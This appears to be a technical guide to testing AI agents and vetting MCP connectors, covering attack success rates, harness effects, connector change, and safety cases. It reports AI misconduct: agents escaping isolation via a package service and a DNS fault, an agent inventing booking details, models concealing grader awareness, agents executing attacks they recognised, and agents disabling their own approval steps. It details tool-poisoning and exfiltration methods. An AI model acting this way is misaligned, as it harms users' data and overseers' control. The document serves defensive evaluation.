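One attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 in this test. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 3.6 percent for that model, so one success in 129 is poor evidence that Opus 5 is safer with the safeguards on. The much larger gap between the two models with the safeguards off is better evidence.

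The 2.3 percent limit applies to a deployment only if the test environments are representative of that deployment. Ordinary use may be safer than these hand-picked environments, or less safe if employees visit kinds of sites that the test left out.

### Pooling several kinds of work

A company may want one number for an agent that does several kinds of work. If 90 percent of the attacks on an agent built on Mythos 5 come through coding and 10 percent through browsing, Anthropic's July rates give a pooled attack success rate of 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 29.7, or about 3.4 percent.

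Browsing contributes 2.97 of the 3.4 percentage points, nearly nine tenths. Halving the coding rate would lower the total by 0.2 points, while halving the browsing rate would lower it by 1.5. If browsing's share of the attacks grew to 20 percent, the total would rise to 6.3 percent without any change in the model.

Each setting's weight should be its share of the attacks the agent meets. Working time is a poor substitute, since an hour on the open web exposes an agent to far more strangers than an hour in a private repository. Because Anthropic used different attackers for coding and browsing, the combined 3.4 percent is a rough guide to priorities rather than a forecast. The company should report the separate rates alongside it.

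### When only the harness changes

Testers can mistake the effect of a harness for a property of the model. Bai and colleagues ran the same four models in three open-source harnesses on 128 tasks, each with an attack planted in a file, message or setting. They ran every task three times from a fresh start. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
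| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.2 was the safest model in Nanobot but slightly less safe than DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw, where attacks succeeded more than four times as often. In one case, it gave away newly changed credentials in OpenClaw but rejected the same request in Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suggest that the harnesses differ in how they show the model where a message came from and who authorised it. The harnesses also differ in their tools and permissions, so this comparison doesn't isolate one cause.

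*MedicalHarness* (2026) describes a way to divide such variation among the model, the harness, the fit between the two, and chance differences between repeated runs. By this method, about two thirds of the variation in the 12 average rates above comes from the model. Most of the rest comes from the harness and from how well it suits each model.

Studies disagree about whether the model or the harness has more effect on ability scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the harness often matters more on long tasks when the models are similarly capable. On one coding benchmark, six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in a standard harness, but moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that harness to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, finds that the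 range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. The model looks more important when the models tested differ more in ability, so neither result gives a general rule.

The largest reported effect on safety comes from OpenAI. After its models broke out of their isolated test environment in July 2026, the company built a test of whether models attack systems outside their task. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the company replaced the research harness and system prompt with those of its products. The figure applies only to that test.

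Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. Testers can run every model in one named harness, or in every harness and report how the results vary. The company with deployment C needs only the first design if it has already chosen a harness. If it is choosing between finished products, it should test each model in the harness that comes with it and describe the winner as a product rather than a model.

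### Other ways to misread a result

An agent may notice that it is being tested. In the flight-booking task, one agent couldn't open the booking site, remarked that this was a "demo/test environment" and invented the reservation details. Baek and colleagues had disguised local addresses and file paths to keep agents from noticing, and such remarks were rare. Anthropic found that Opus 5 voiced suspicion less often than three earlier models, but its study of the model's internal activity detected cases in which Opus 5 was aware of a grader and didn't mention it. Testers should search the logs for such remarks, but finding none doesn't prove that the agent believed the work was real.

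Recognising an attack doesn't guarantee a safe response. MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw identified a risk in 97.9 percent of runs, yet attacks succeeded in 31.2 percent. In at least 29 percent of runs, then, the agent identified a risk and still carried out the attack. *REDAgentBench* (2026) calls this the "Recognition-Execution Gap". A tester who counted warnings as safe outcomes would have recorded these runs as safe. Testers should also count blocked attempts separately, because they aren't safe behaviour.

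### What another team needs to repeat the test

- The exact model version and settings, along with any other model that answers some of the requests.
- The harness. Gertler and colleagues divide it into eight parts: planning, context and memory, tool interfaces, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, checks and logs, and the software that handles retries and time limits. They keep sandboxing and permissions apart because an agent can delete the wrong files without leaving its sandbox, and approval rules can't contain a program that has escaped.
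- The full tool definitions. *SoK* also asks for seeds and for hashes of prompts and policies. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and a different code reveals that someone has changed the text.
- The scenarios. *AgentRedBench* (2026) keeps each one in a single file with the allowed connectors, the user's request, and descriptions of what counts as a successful attack and as a completed task.
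- Who attacked, what they knew about the system, how many attempts they had and whether they could adapt.
- How the testers scored the runs, how often people agreed with the scores, and what happened to blocked, untested and unfinished runs. Singapore left out 17 runs of Korea's tasks that had reached the limit.
- Counts as well as percentages. For model A on Singapore's own tasks, Baek and colleagues give a safety score of 80.0 percent next to the count 242 of 284, which is 85.2 percent. Readers could not have noticed the discrepancy from the percentage alone.

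Some agents can also edit their own harness during a run. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that relaxes a test, then gives a tool write access, then turns off the approval step for that tool. Testers should therefore record the configuration at the start and end of each run and log any changes in between.

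## Checking third-party servers and connectors, and rechecking them after changes

Many of the tools in deployment C, the office assistant, come from outside suppliers, who write the tool descriptions and run the code behind them. The suppliers can change both after the company finishes testing. The company therefore has to check a supplier's server before approving it and decide in advance which later changes require another test.

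### How a server can mislead a model

An attacker who controls an MCP server can plant instructions in its tool descriptions or in the results it returns. Researchers call the first method "tool poisoning", and it can affect the model before the model has called any of the server's tools.

A tool result can contain a false error message, along with steps the agent must take to fix the error. It can also contain a fake new request from the user, or a notice that another tool has replaced this one.

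A server can give a tool the same or nearly the same name as a trusted tool to attract calls meant for the trusted tool. According to the *Tools* chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026), tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. Applications should then add a server identifier to each tool's name. The name a server gives itself is not a safe identifier, because another server may use the same one.

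A server can also behave well until the company approves it and then become harmful, which security researchers call a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, describes servers that replace their descriptions after an audit, change their code but keep the same description, or move to an attacker's address.

One server can affect how the model uses another, because the model reads all the tool descriptions in one context. Suppose a weather tool's description contains a rule about how to open files. When an employee asks for a document, the agent may follow the rule and use the company's trusted file connector to read something private. Giving the weather server fewer permissions wouldn't help, because the weather tool never runs and the harmful call uses the file connector's permissions. The call log would show only the trusted connector being used.

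### Three benchmarks of attacks through servers

| | MCPTox | MCP Security Bench | MCP-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack types | 3 | 12 | 20 |
| Test cases | 1,312 | 2,000 | 245 |
| Models | 20 model settings | 9 | 13 |
| An attack succeeds if | the agent issues the harmful call | the workspace shows the harm | a program finds signs of the attack's success in the record of the run |
| Lowest and highest success rate | 5.1% and 72.8% | 19.7% and 60.9% | 29.8% and 48.2% |

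Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, used 45 live servers with 353 tools. They added one poisoned tool to a server's real tools, gave the agent an ordinary request and recorded which call it made. The most effective attacks left the choice of tool alone and altered one of its inputs, such as the recipient of an email. These worked 46.7 percent of the time on average. Attacks that made the agent call a different tool worked 27 to 37 percent of the time, depending on the method. The highest rate for any model was 72.8 percent, for OpenAI's o1-mini. (The published version, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), counts 1,348 test cases instead of 1,312.)

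These rates leave out some cases in which the description misled the agent. An attack counted only if the agent misused a legitimate tool, but in 18.9 percent of failed attacks the agent called the poisoned tool itself. Agents almost never recognised the attack, and the highest refusal rate was below 3 percent.

Wang and colleagues also took instructions that another benchmark plants in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. Against the model Qwen3-8B, these instructions succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 41.8 percent for attacks written for tool descriptions. A company that has tested its assistant only with instructions planted in emails therefore knows little about how the assistant handles a poisoned tool description.

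Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, ran the tools instead of only recording the calls. They combined 304 ordinary tools with more than 400 malicious ones and inspected the workspace afterwards. Attacks succeeded 40.7 percent of the time on average across the nine models. The most effective attack, at 74.0 percent, was a tool that requested information it didn't need. In the paper's example, a park lookup tool requests the name of the model calling it. That leak is mild, but a tool could request a home address in the same way. Tool results that impersonated the user succeeded 50.7 percent of the time, false errors 43.4 percent, and instructions in tool descriptions 17.0 percent.

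Zong and colleagues gave agents multistep tasks on real servers and paired each task with one attack. In one case, the user asks about Johnson & Johnson shares, and a poisoned description makes the agent look up Tesla instead. Descriptions that redirected the agent to another tool worked 70.6 percent of the time, while other kinds of poisoned description averaged 19.1 percent. Attacks on the host application had the highest success rate, 81.9 percent, but these attacks start from an application that someone has already tampered with, so they aren't evidence about connectors. A safety warning in the prompt lowered the overall success rate only from 39.9 to 38.7 percent. The rate for attacks with imitated names was 9 percentage points higher with the warning.

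### Are stronger models more vulnerable?

All three papers report that more capable models tend to be easier to attack. They attribute this to such models following instructions more closely, including the attacker's. In MCPTox, turning on reasoning raised the average attack success rate across four sizes of Qwen3 from 15 to 45 percent. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) calls the overall pattern a "Paradox of Capability". In its tests, the five most capable models carried out the attack in over 89 percent of cases, and GPT-4o did so nearly every time.

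Part of this pattern comes from how researchers count successful attacks. The attacks usually require the agent to complete several steps, and a weak model may fail because it can't manage them. As in any attack test, that kind of failure is weak evidence that the model is safe. In the MCP Security Bench, Llama 3.1 8B followed instructions planted in descriptions 4.9 percent of the time, compared with 66.9 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet.

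The evidence was mixed even among the older models. Zong and colleagues found that models with higher task success tended to resist attacks less. The correlation was −0.57, so differences in task success account for about a third of the variation in resistance. But GPT-5 completed more tasks than GPT-4o and also resisted more attacks. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Zong's team found no significant difference between reasoning models and others.

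Results for 2026 models contradict the general claim. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in 12 frameworks (software kits for building agents) with 45 attack scenarios. Overall, 22.9 percent of the attacks succeeded, but the rate ranged from 0.4 percent for Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models in the test, to 49.7 percent for Amazon's Nova Pro. Only 8 of 530 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description, a far higher refusal rate than that of any model in MCPTox.

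Developers can evidently train a capable model to distrust tool descriptions, but not every strong model is safe. Shaikh and Montaruli saw Claude Sonnet 5 identify an attack as a prompt injection and then send the data anyway. Most of their scenarios also build on published techniques, which developers may have used in training. A stronger attacker succeeded far more often in Anthropic's September coding tests, so new attacks may succeed more than 0.4 percent of the time.

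Shaikh and Montaruli checked how much harm each successful attack did. In 64.9 percent of the successes, the agent made the call the attacker wanted, but the researchers saw no contact with the attacker's address. In another 23.0 percent, the agent contacted that address. In the remaining 12.1 percent, or about 3 percent of all valid runs, a planted secret arrived there. A company that blocks unknown network addresses should care most about the 64.9 percent, because a call to a trusted tool can do damage without contacting the attacker.

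The choice of framework mostly made little difference. Attacks succeeded between 23 and 26 percent of the time on nine of the 12, and an inspection of the code found no deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions in any of them. Two others had lower rates by accident. Pydantic AI rejects duplicate tool names, which helped bring its rate down to 16.6 percent, and restrictions on how AG2 runs tools lowered its rate to 4.6 percent. The researchers filed five reports with four vendors, who rejected them all. A company that builds on one of these frameworks has to check for poisoned descriptions itself.

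### Inspecting a server by itself

1. Establish who runs the server and which internet address it uses. Its name in a registry is not enough, because the operator can move a server to another address and keep the name.
2. Save the complete tool list, including inputs and any general instructions to the model. Fetch it with the kind of account that employees will use, since a server may offer different tools to users with different permissions.
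3. Read the text in a viewer that shows invisible characters. Some attacks use characters that don't appear on a screen but still reach the model. Look for passages about other suppliers' tools, and for inputs that a tool shouldn't need.
4. Compare the permission scopes with what the tools do. A connector that only searches files has no need for the right to delete them.
5. Call every tool with test data and a test account. Check what changed in the outside service and, if the server runs on the company's own computers, record its network traffic.

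Scanning software can help with the third step but can't replace a reader. Shaikh and Montaruli tested a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns in descriptions. It caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and raised false alarms on 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2 percent). It couldn't catch attacks in tool results, which don't exist until someone calls the tool.

A server's popularity is weak evidence that it is secure. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and compared the findings with the number of stars users had given each project on GitHub. After adjustment for code size and age, servers with about 2.7 times as many stars had only 22 percent lower odds of a serious weakness. The number of stars by itself had almost no correlation with the number of findings.

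Scans don't show how many servers are malicious, because a finding is not proof of an attack. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports findings of tool poisoning on 47 of 414 live servers audited in July 2026. Kraishan checked 294 findings of other kinds by hand, and only 56 percent were correct. An evaluator should read any flagged description and ask the supplier about odd passages before rejecting the server.

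### Testing it beside the other connectors

A server that passes inspection on its own may still cause problems when connected alongside other tools. For deployment C, testers should run a paired test of the assistant's ordinary tasks, with and without the new server connected. Most of these tasks should be unrelated to the server, so that testers can catch faults such as a weather service changing how the assistant sends email.

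Testers need to compare the inputs of each call as well as the tools called. In MCPTox, changing an input was the most effective attack method, and comparing only tool names would have missed it. The assistant would still have called the email tool once, but with the wrong recipient.

The test should include tools with similar names. If the company already has a file search and the new connector brings another, testers can check which one the assistant chooses and whether private queries now go to the new supplier. This can happen without malice, since a supplier may have written a description that makes its tool sound like the better choice.

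A clean result covers only the server's present behaviour. To find out what would happen if an approved supplier turned hostile, testers can connect their own server with a description that asks for something harmless and easy to spot, such as a marker word in each file name. They should also put the same request in the description of a familiar tool, because attacks in *When the Manual Lies* worked 95.2 percent of the time through a trusted tool and 82.8 percent through a newly added one. Testers can check whether data would leak by planting secrets and setting up a test address that records incoming traffic, as Shaikh and Montaruli did.

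### Finding out where the data goes

A connector may pass data on to companies that the deployer has never assessed. For *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI*, PromptArmor reviewed all 487 connectors then in Claude's directory and judged that 189 of them (39 percent) were likely to call another AI service. PromptArmor doesn't report watching the connectors' traffic, so the true number could be higher or lower.

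The problem is much smaller when counted by tool. PromptArmor flagged 386 of 7,517 tools, about 5 percent. The largest groups of flagged tools generate content (109 tools), search by meaning (85), and summarise or answer questions (81). In Box's connector, 5 of 20 tools use Box's own AI to read documents. A company that objects to this could block those 5 and keep the other 15.

According to PromptArmor, a search of meeting recordings through Zoom's connector may send the query to any of twelve subcontractors, which use ten model families. The company should ask such a supplier which services receive its data, in which countries, how long they keep it, and whether they train models on it. The answers can go out of date without any visible change to the connector, because the supplier can replace the model behind a tool without changing the tool's description.

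A second model also adds a security risk. If a tool summarises a contract that contains planted instructions, the outside model may follow them and return a false summary. The assistant then reads that summary as an ordinary tool result. Deployment C's protections that inspect the original document wouldn't help, because the document never enters the assistant's context. Testers should therefore plant instructions in documents that these tools read, and check the summaries.

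### How often connectors change

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 (37 percent) changed. Existing connectors gained 1,686 tools, and 21 read-only connectors, 16 in ChatGPT and 5 in Claude, gained tools that can write. PromptArmor sells software that monitors such changes, so it has an incentive to make them look alarming.

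A company that approved the Dropbox, Miro or Slack connector in early May would have had a very different one by July. Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24. Ten of those could write, up from three, and four could delete or overwrite data, up from none. It also went from no listed permission scopes to eight and began including instructions for the model. Miro, an online whiteboard, went from 5 tools to 31, and the number that could write rose from one to 15. Slack went from 14 tools to 32, with new ones that delete messages and invite people to channels.

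The 37 percent figure is more useful than the headline rate of one change every nine minutes. That rate amounts to about 6,700 changes in six weeks, or fewer than three per connector, and some vendors accounted for far more than their share, with 310 changes at Datadog alone. The 37 percent figure may be too low for connectors that were available throughout. The study's first counts show only 1,442 connectors in the two directories, so many of the 2,517 probably joined later and had less time to change.

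Researchers without PromptArmor's commercial interest have found similar instability elsewhere. Kraishan examined 8,900 servers with more than one published version in the public registry. He found that 51.1 percent had changed their advertised description, software packages or addresses, and 4.2 percent had moved to a different host under the same name. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that, by the latest versions, suppliers had modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and retired another 22.1 percent.

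Suppose deployment C has ten connectors. If 37 percent of connectors change in six weeks, each has a 63 percent chance of staying the same. If they change independently, the chance that all ten stay the same is 0.63^10, or about 1 percent. The company should therefore be almost certain that at least one will change, and expect three or four to do so.

Connectors sometimes change for a shared reason. For example, ChatGPT introduced a field in which connectors can give the model instructions, and 283 connectors were using it by the end of June. Shared changes like this make the chance that a particular company sees no change at all somewhat higher than 1 percent. But Slack, GitHub and other widely used connectors were among those that changed most, which lowers that chance for a typical office.

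The most worrying changes are much rarer. The 21 read-only connectors that gained write tools are 0.8 percent of the total. By the same calculation, a deployment with ten typical connectors has about an 8 percent chance of such a change in six weeks, and about a 50 percent chance over a year if the pace stays the same. A company that ran its whole test suite after every change would spend most of its effort on minor changes, and could avoid much of that work by sorting changes first.

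### Pinning versions and comparing tool lists

If a server runs on the company's own computers, the company can pin it by installing one exact version and turning off automatic updates. It should also pin the packages the server depends on. Pinning blocks security fixes too, so someone has to review new versions on a schedule.

The company can't pin a server that the supplier hosts, because the supplier decides which code runs. The registry doesn't help either, because Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of its 72,606 version records. The company can instead save the tool list it approved and automatically compare it with the list the server offers at the start of each session. The comparison should cover descriptions, inputs, permission scopes, instructions to the model and the server's address. If anything differs, the harness can keep using the unchanged tools and block the rest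 until someone has reviewed them.

New tools should start blocked even if they are labelled "read-only", since the supplier writes the labels. PromptArmor found 12 existing tools that changed from read-only to write access during its study, so a tool that was harmless when approved needs the same protection. If a product lets an owner block individual actions, the owner should check whether new actions are blocked or allowed by default.

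Comparing lists can't detect new code behind an unchanged description. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a check that sends each tool the same test requests over time and compares the answers. In one study of 16 servers, seven tools gave different answers after 22 days or more, although none of the recorded version numbers had changed. Some differences are expected, since a tool that reports current conditions should give different answers as conditions change. In a simulated rug pull, the check cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3 to 1.7 percent. But it accepted four of the seven tools whose answers had changed. For three of those four, the researchers had recorded only one test request, so testers should save several requests per tool.

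PromptArmor suggests using a connector's past rate of change to estimate its future risk. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), based on 89 days of registry data, warns that rechecking only the servers with a history of change misses others that change. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text the reviewer saw and checking every server periodically. Comparing a saved list with the current one takes almost no effort, so the company can do it for all ten connectors and use past changes only to decide which ones get more of a reviewer's time.

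### Which changes need a new test

A change needs a full test if it gives the system a new capability or sends data somewhere new. It needs a partial test if it only changes what the model reads or how it calls an existing tool. The table applies this rule to the kinds of change that PromptArmor counted.

| Change | Number in six weeks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New icon, or the same tools in a different order | Not reported | None, but record it |
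| Rewritten tool description | 1,127 | Partial, or full if the text mentions other tools |
| Changed inputs | 664 tools | Partial, or full if the tool now asks for private data |
| New instructions to the model | 283 connectors | Partial, or full if they apply beyond the connector |
| New tool that only reads | Some of the 1,686 new tools | Partial, or full if it reaches private data or strangers' text for the first time |
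| New tool that writes or sends | Some of the 1,686 new tools | Full |
| New permission scope | 86 | Full |
| New network address | 50 connectors | Full |

In a partial test, testers read the new text and rerun two sets of scenarios. The first contains every chain of calls that includes the changed tool. The second is a fixed set of ordinary tasks with all the connectors on, because a new description can affect how the model uses other suppliers' tools. In a full test, testers vet the server again and rerun the attack scenarios in every chosen configuration that includes it.

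PromptArmor gives an example of new instructions that look harmless. The connector for Aleph tells the model to submit feedback whenever a tool returns a wrong or incomplete result. That feedback could include the data the employee was working on and send it outside the company. Adding this instruction therefore warrants a full test, even though no permission has changed.

A company should run at least a partial test after removing a tool, because an agent that loses a way to report problems may behave worse. Small changes can also add up, so a company could, for example, run a full test after ten partial ones or six months, whichever comes first. These numbers are a matter of judgement, and a company whose assistant can make payments should choose lower ones.

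### When tools appear during a session

Some systems can acquire tools while they work. An agent may search a registry for a server and connect to it, or a server may offer new tools halfway through a task. Nobody can write a complete inventory of tools for such a deployment. But if the model only searches a fixed catalogue, testers can export the whole catalogue beforehand.

WebMCP lets a web page offer tools to an agent that visits it. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In two kinds of attack, the agent called a malicious tool simply because it was present. These attacks worked every time on the older models and 94 to 100 percent of the time on the newer ones. Attacks that relied on a persuasive description were less reliable, and some were less effective on newer models. The success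 rate of one fell from 74 to 59 percent, and that of another from 35 to 17 percent. A better model may therefore detect a suspicious description, but it can't detect that a plausible tool comes from the wrong source unless the harness shows it the source.

The company can make such a deployment testable by fixing the tool list when a session starts and ignoring later additions. If the work requires new tools, the harness should limit what unknown tools can do. For example, it could allow them only in sessions that contain no private data, require approval for every call to them, and restrict the network addresses they can use.

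Testers then test those limits rather than particular tools. They can introduce a harmless unknown tool during a task, give it a tempting name, and check whether the harness blocks it or asks for approval. They should repeat this in a session where the model has already opened a private file. If the harness passes the file's contents to the new tool without asking for approval, the limit has failed, even if the model behaved well in the other runs.

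### What the July 2026 revision changed

On 28 July 2026 the protocol's maintainers released a new version of the specification. The announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026) presents it mainly as a way to make servers easier to run at scale, but several of the changes also affect how a company checks those servers.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) begins with the removal of sessions. Previously, an application and a server exchanged messages to open a session, and the server could store data until the session ended. Now each request includes the protocol version and the features the application supports, so any copy of the server can answer it. Operators can spread requests across many machines without sharing session data among them. Servers must also answer a new request, `server/discover`, by listing the versions and features they support.

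A server that needs to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now returns an identifier called a handle, which the model passes back in later calls. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that an attacker who reads or inserts a handle through prompt injection could use it like a password. Under the specification's guidance, a server that knows who is calling should check on every call whether that user may use the handle, which makes a stolen handle useless by itself. A server without user accounts can check only the handle, so its handles should be hard to guess and expire soon. Testers can try one user's handle from another user's account, and the server should refuse it.

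The tool list is also more predictable. It may still change over time and vary with the user's permissions, but it must not differ between connections or change because of an earlier request on the same connection. So a tester and an employee with the same permissions should see the same list at the same moment. Servers should also return the tools in a consistent order, which makes automatic comparison easier.

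Every tool list must now state how long an application may keep a copy. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind this rule, calls the period an estimate and not a guarantee, and a server may change its tools before the period ends. By default, the official Python kit for building servers marks each list as immediately out of date and private to one user, which Model Context Protocol calls "always safe". An operator who sets a longer period reduces traffic, but applications may then work from an old list.

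Servers can send a notice when their tools change, but under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), an application receives these notices only if it has asked for them. If a server on the same computer restarts, the application has to ask again. A missing notice is therefore poor evidence that nothing has changed, and the company should fetch a fresh list of tools to compare with the approved one.

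Requests sent over the internet must now name the tool in a header, a short label that network equipment can read without opening the rest of the message. A company can use this to block a particular tool at its network gateway, even if the application fails to. Servers can also mark some inputs for applications to copy into headers. The specification advises against marking passwords and personal data, since every intermediary on the route could read them. An evaluator should look for marked inputs in the saved tool list.

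The revision also changes how a server requests information during a call. The server now returns a result that lists the information required, instead of sending the application a separate request, and the application repeats the call with the answers. This can make a system safer, for instance if a database tool prompts the user to confirm a deletion. But a malicious server can also use it to request information it shouldn't have. Testers should trigger these requests and check that employees can see which server sent them.

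Applications must now keep credentials from different authorization servers separate and check which server responded before completing a sign-in. Operators have at least twelve months before the maintainers remove features marked as outdated, including one that lets a server request text from the application's model.

A tool's definition still has no field for a version number or a signature, so the company has to keep its own record of the text it approved. A supplier that moves to the new revision may also have to rewrite how its server stores data and recognises users. If it does, the company should run a full test even if the tool list looks identical, because the code that keeps users' data separate has changed.

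## Writing a safety case for a stated set of tools

The company now has an inventory of deployment C, attack success rates for the configurations it tested, and a record of the connectors it approved. Someone still has to decide whether the office assistant is safe enough to use. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so others can check it.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the safety case to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Aircraft and car makers adopted it later, and it has attracted wide interest among AI developers since 2024. The researchers, from the University of York, argue that work on AI has borrowed the name and the basic idea but left out much of the engineering practice behind them.

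### The parts of a safety case

- Claim: a statement that someone could prove wrong. "The assistant is secure" is too vague. "An outsider has less than a 10 percent chance of getting a contract out through the assistant in the next six months" is specific enough.
- Context: the conditions under which the claim should hold, including who uses the system and for what.
- Evidence: test results, permission settings, logs and records of design decisions.
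- Argument: the reasons why this evidence supports the claim.
- Doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters: anything that would make the claim false or break its link to the evidence.

Authors sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that goes straight from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. For deployment C, "no attack succeeded in 300 tests" supports a claim about real attacks only if the test emails resemble what attackers would send, the scoring program would have detected a leak, and employees use the configuration that was tested. Once the author writes these assumptions down, a reviewer can question each one.

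Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. In the York researchers' example, the top box contains the claim that an AI system does not lead to a catastrophe in a stated operational context. Two dangers appear below it: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. The diagram lists controls for each danger during development, at deployment and afterwards, with the evidence at the bottom. Most of the percentages in the evidence boxes are still the placeholder "X", so the example shows how to arrange an argument but doesn't establish whether any system is safe.

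The researchers suggest two possible contexts: use in critical transport infrastructure and public access through a programming interface. For an agent, the second is far too broad because it could cover deployments A, C and D, so the context has to include the tool surface. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, includes a similar condition when it describes the model Astra as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". A statement of what a model can't do also needs to specify the tools and access it covers.

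Putting the tool list in the context statement also makes it clear that adding a new connector takes the system outside the safety claim. If the list appears only in a technical appendix, a manager may add a connector and assume that the claim still holds.

### Which arguments survive a change of tools

In a safety case, one can argue that the system is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model has behaved well in tests. Most cases combine these arguments, and a change of tools affects each differently.

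| Argument | Example | After adding a tool | After removing a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The chat window can't email a contract | Fails at once if the tool supplies the missing ability | Usually still holds |
| Safeguards | An employee approves every outgoing email | Holds only if the safeguard covers the new route | Holds unless the safeguard relied on that tool |
| Good behaviour | The model ignored planted instructions in tests | Unknown until testers repeat the tests | Also unknown, since some tools make a model behave better |

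An inability argument depends most directly on the tools. The company can be almost certain that deployment A, the chat window, won't email contracts to a competitor, because A has no access to contracts or email. This argument doesn't rely on the model's good behaviour and needs little testing. But if someone gives A an email connector and a file connector, the argument's premises become false, even if the model behaves well. An argument that the model lacks the necessary skill also depends on the tools, because a tool can supply the skill.

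Safeguards carry over to new tools if they control something every route shares. A rule that employees approve outgoing email still works after the company replaces one email service with another, provided the harness applies it to both. The rule would not cover a new chat connector that can message people at other firms. A network gateway that checks all outgoing traffic would cover both email and chat, though its error rate might differ between the two. Anthropic's probes, for instance, were less effective in computer use than in coding.

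The argument that a model behaves well may not carry over to new tools, although it seems the argument most likely to, since the model's weights stay the same. Planted instructions took over Mythos 5 far more often in the browser than in coding. A new tool puts the model in a situation that the old tests didn't cover, though this doesn't prove that the model will behave badly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers it hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

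OpenAI changes its mix of arguments as a model gains access to more systems. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), one of OpenAI's four layers of protection limits the files, tools and networks a model can reach. The others are the model's own alignment, safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring.

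During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Employees later use the model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack workspace and its source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. It can no longer argue that the model has no access to these systems, so it relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. Before giving employees the model, OpenAI tests its behaviour, partly by replaying records of employees' work with the company's coding agent.

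An inability argument can also fail without any change to the tool list. According to 日本時事新聞, on 20 September 2026 an agent in a training exercise was supposed to have no internet access, but it used a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. This would have defeated a safety case that relied only on the missing internet connection. Monitoring detected the activity within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It then added blocks in two independent layers.

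### The operating envelope and the layered case

A layered safety case divides the work among the people who know each part, because the integrator can't retrain the model and the model developer can't inspect every office assistant. Each author states what is true of their own part and what they assume about the others.

| Author | Statement | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Inside the operating envelope, the model follows planted instructions in no more than a given share of a named set of tests | The harness marks outside content and keeps the probes on |
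| Integrator | The system stays inside the envelope, and the harness blocks any tool outside it | Each connector does what its author guarantees |
| Connector author | The connector contacts only the listed addresses, changes only the listed kinds of data, and keeps the same tools until an announced date | The harness sends the employee's own access token |

The operating envelope connects these statements. For deployment C, it might allow three named connectors, reading files but not deleting them, and web pages from 40 approved sites. It might also exclude the payroll folder and require approval of every outgoing email. The integrator needs software that enforces these limits, because a written envelope doesn't stop an employee from switching on a fourth connector.

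A reviewer then checks that someone has guaranteed each assumption. If the developer measured the model in a harness that marks every email as outside content, but the integrator's harness inserts emails as plain text, the developer's result may be accurate and still not apply to C. A connector author who promises to keep data "confidential" may mean that no other customer can see it, while the company means that no subcontractor can.

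Even when all the assumptions match, the layers together may not make the system safe. Suppose the company adds a calendar connector. Its author guarantees that it creates events only in the employee's calendar and contacts only the calendar service. The file connector's author guarantees that it opens only files the employee may open. A planted email contains instructions to create an event, paste a contract into the description and invite an outside guest. The assistant follows them, and the calendar service emails the invitation, including the contract, to the guest. Both guarantees still hold, but the approval prompt for outgoing email never appeared.

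OpenAI's models used an ordinary internal service in a similar way when they broke out of their test environment in July 2026. The service let isolated agents fetch software packages. According to 日本時事新聞, the models wrote files to it and used it as a message board between agents that were supposed to be separate, and also reached the internet through it. Storing files and fetching packages are normal functions of such a service, so a guarantee that it performed them correctly would not have ruled out either use.

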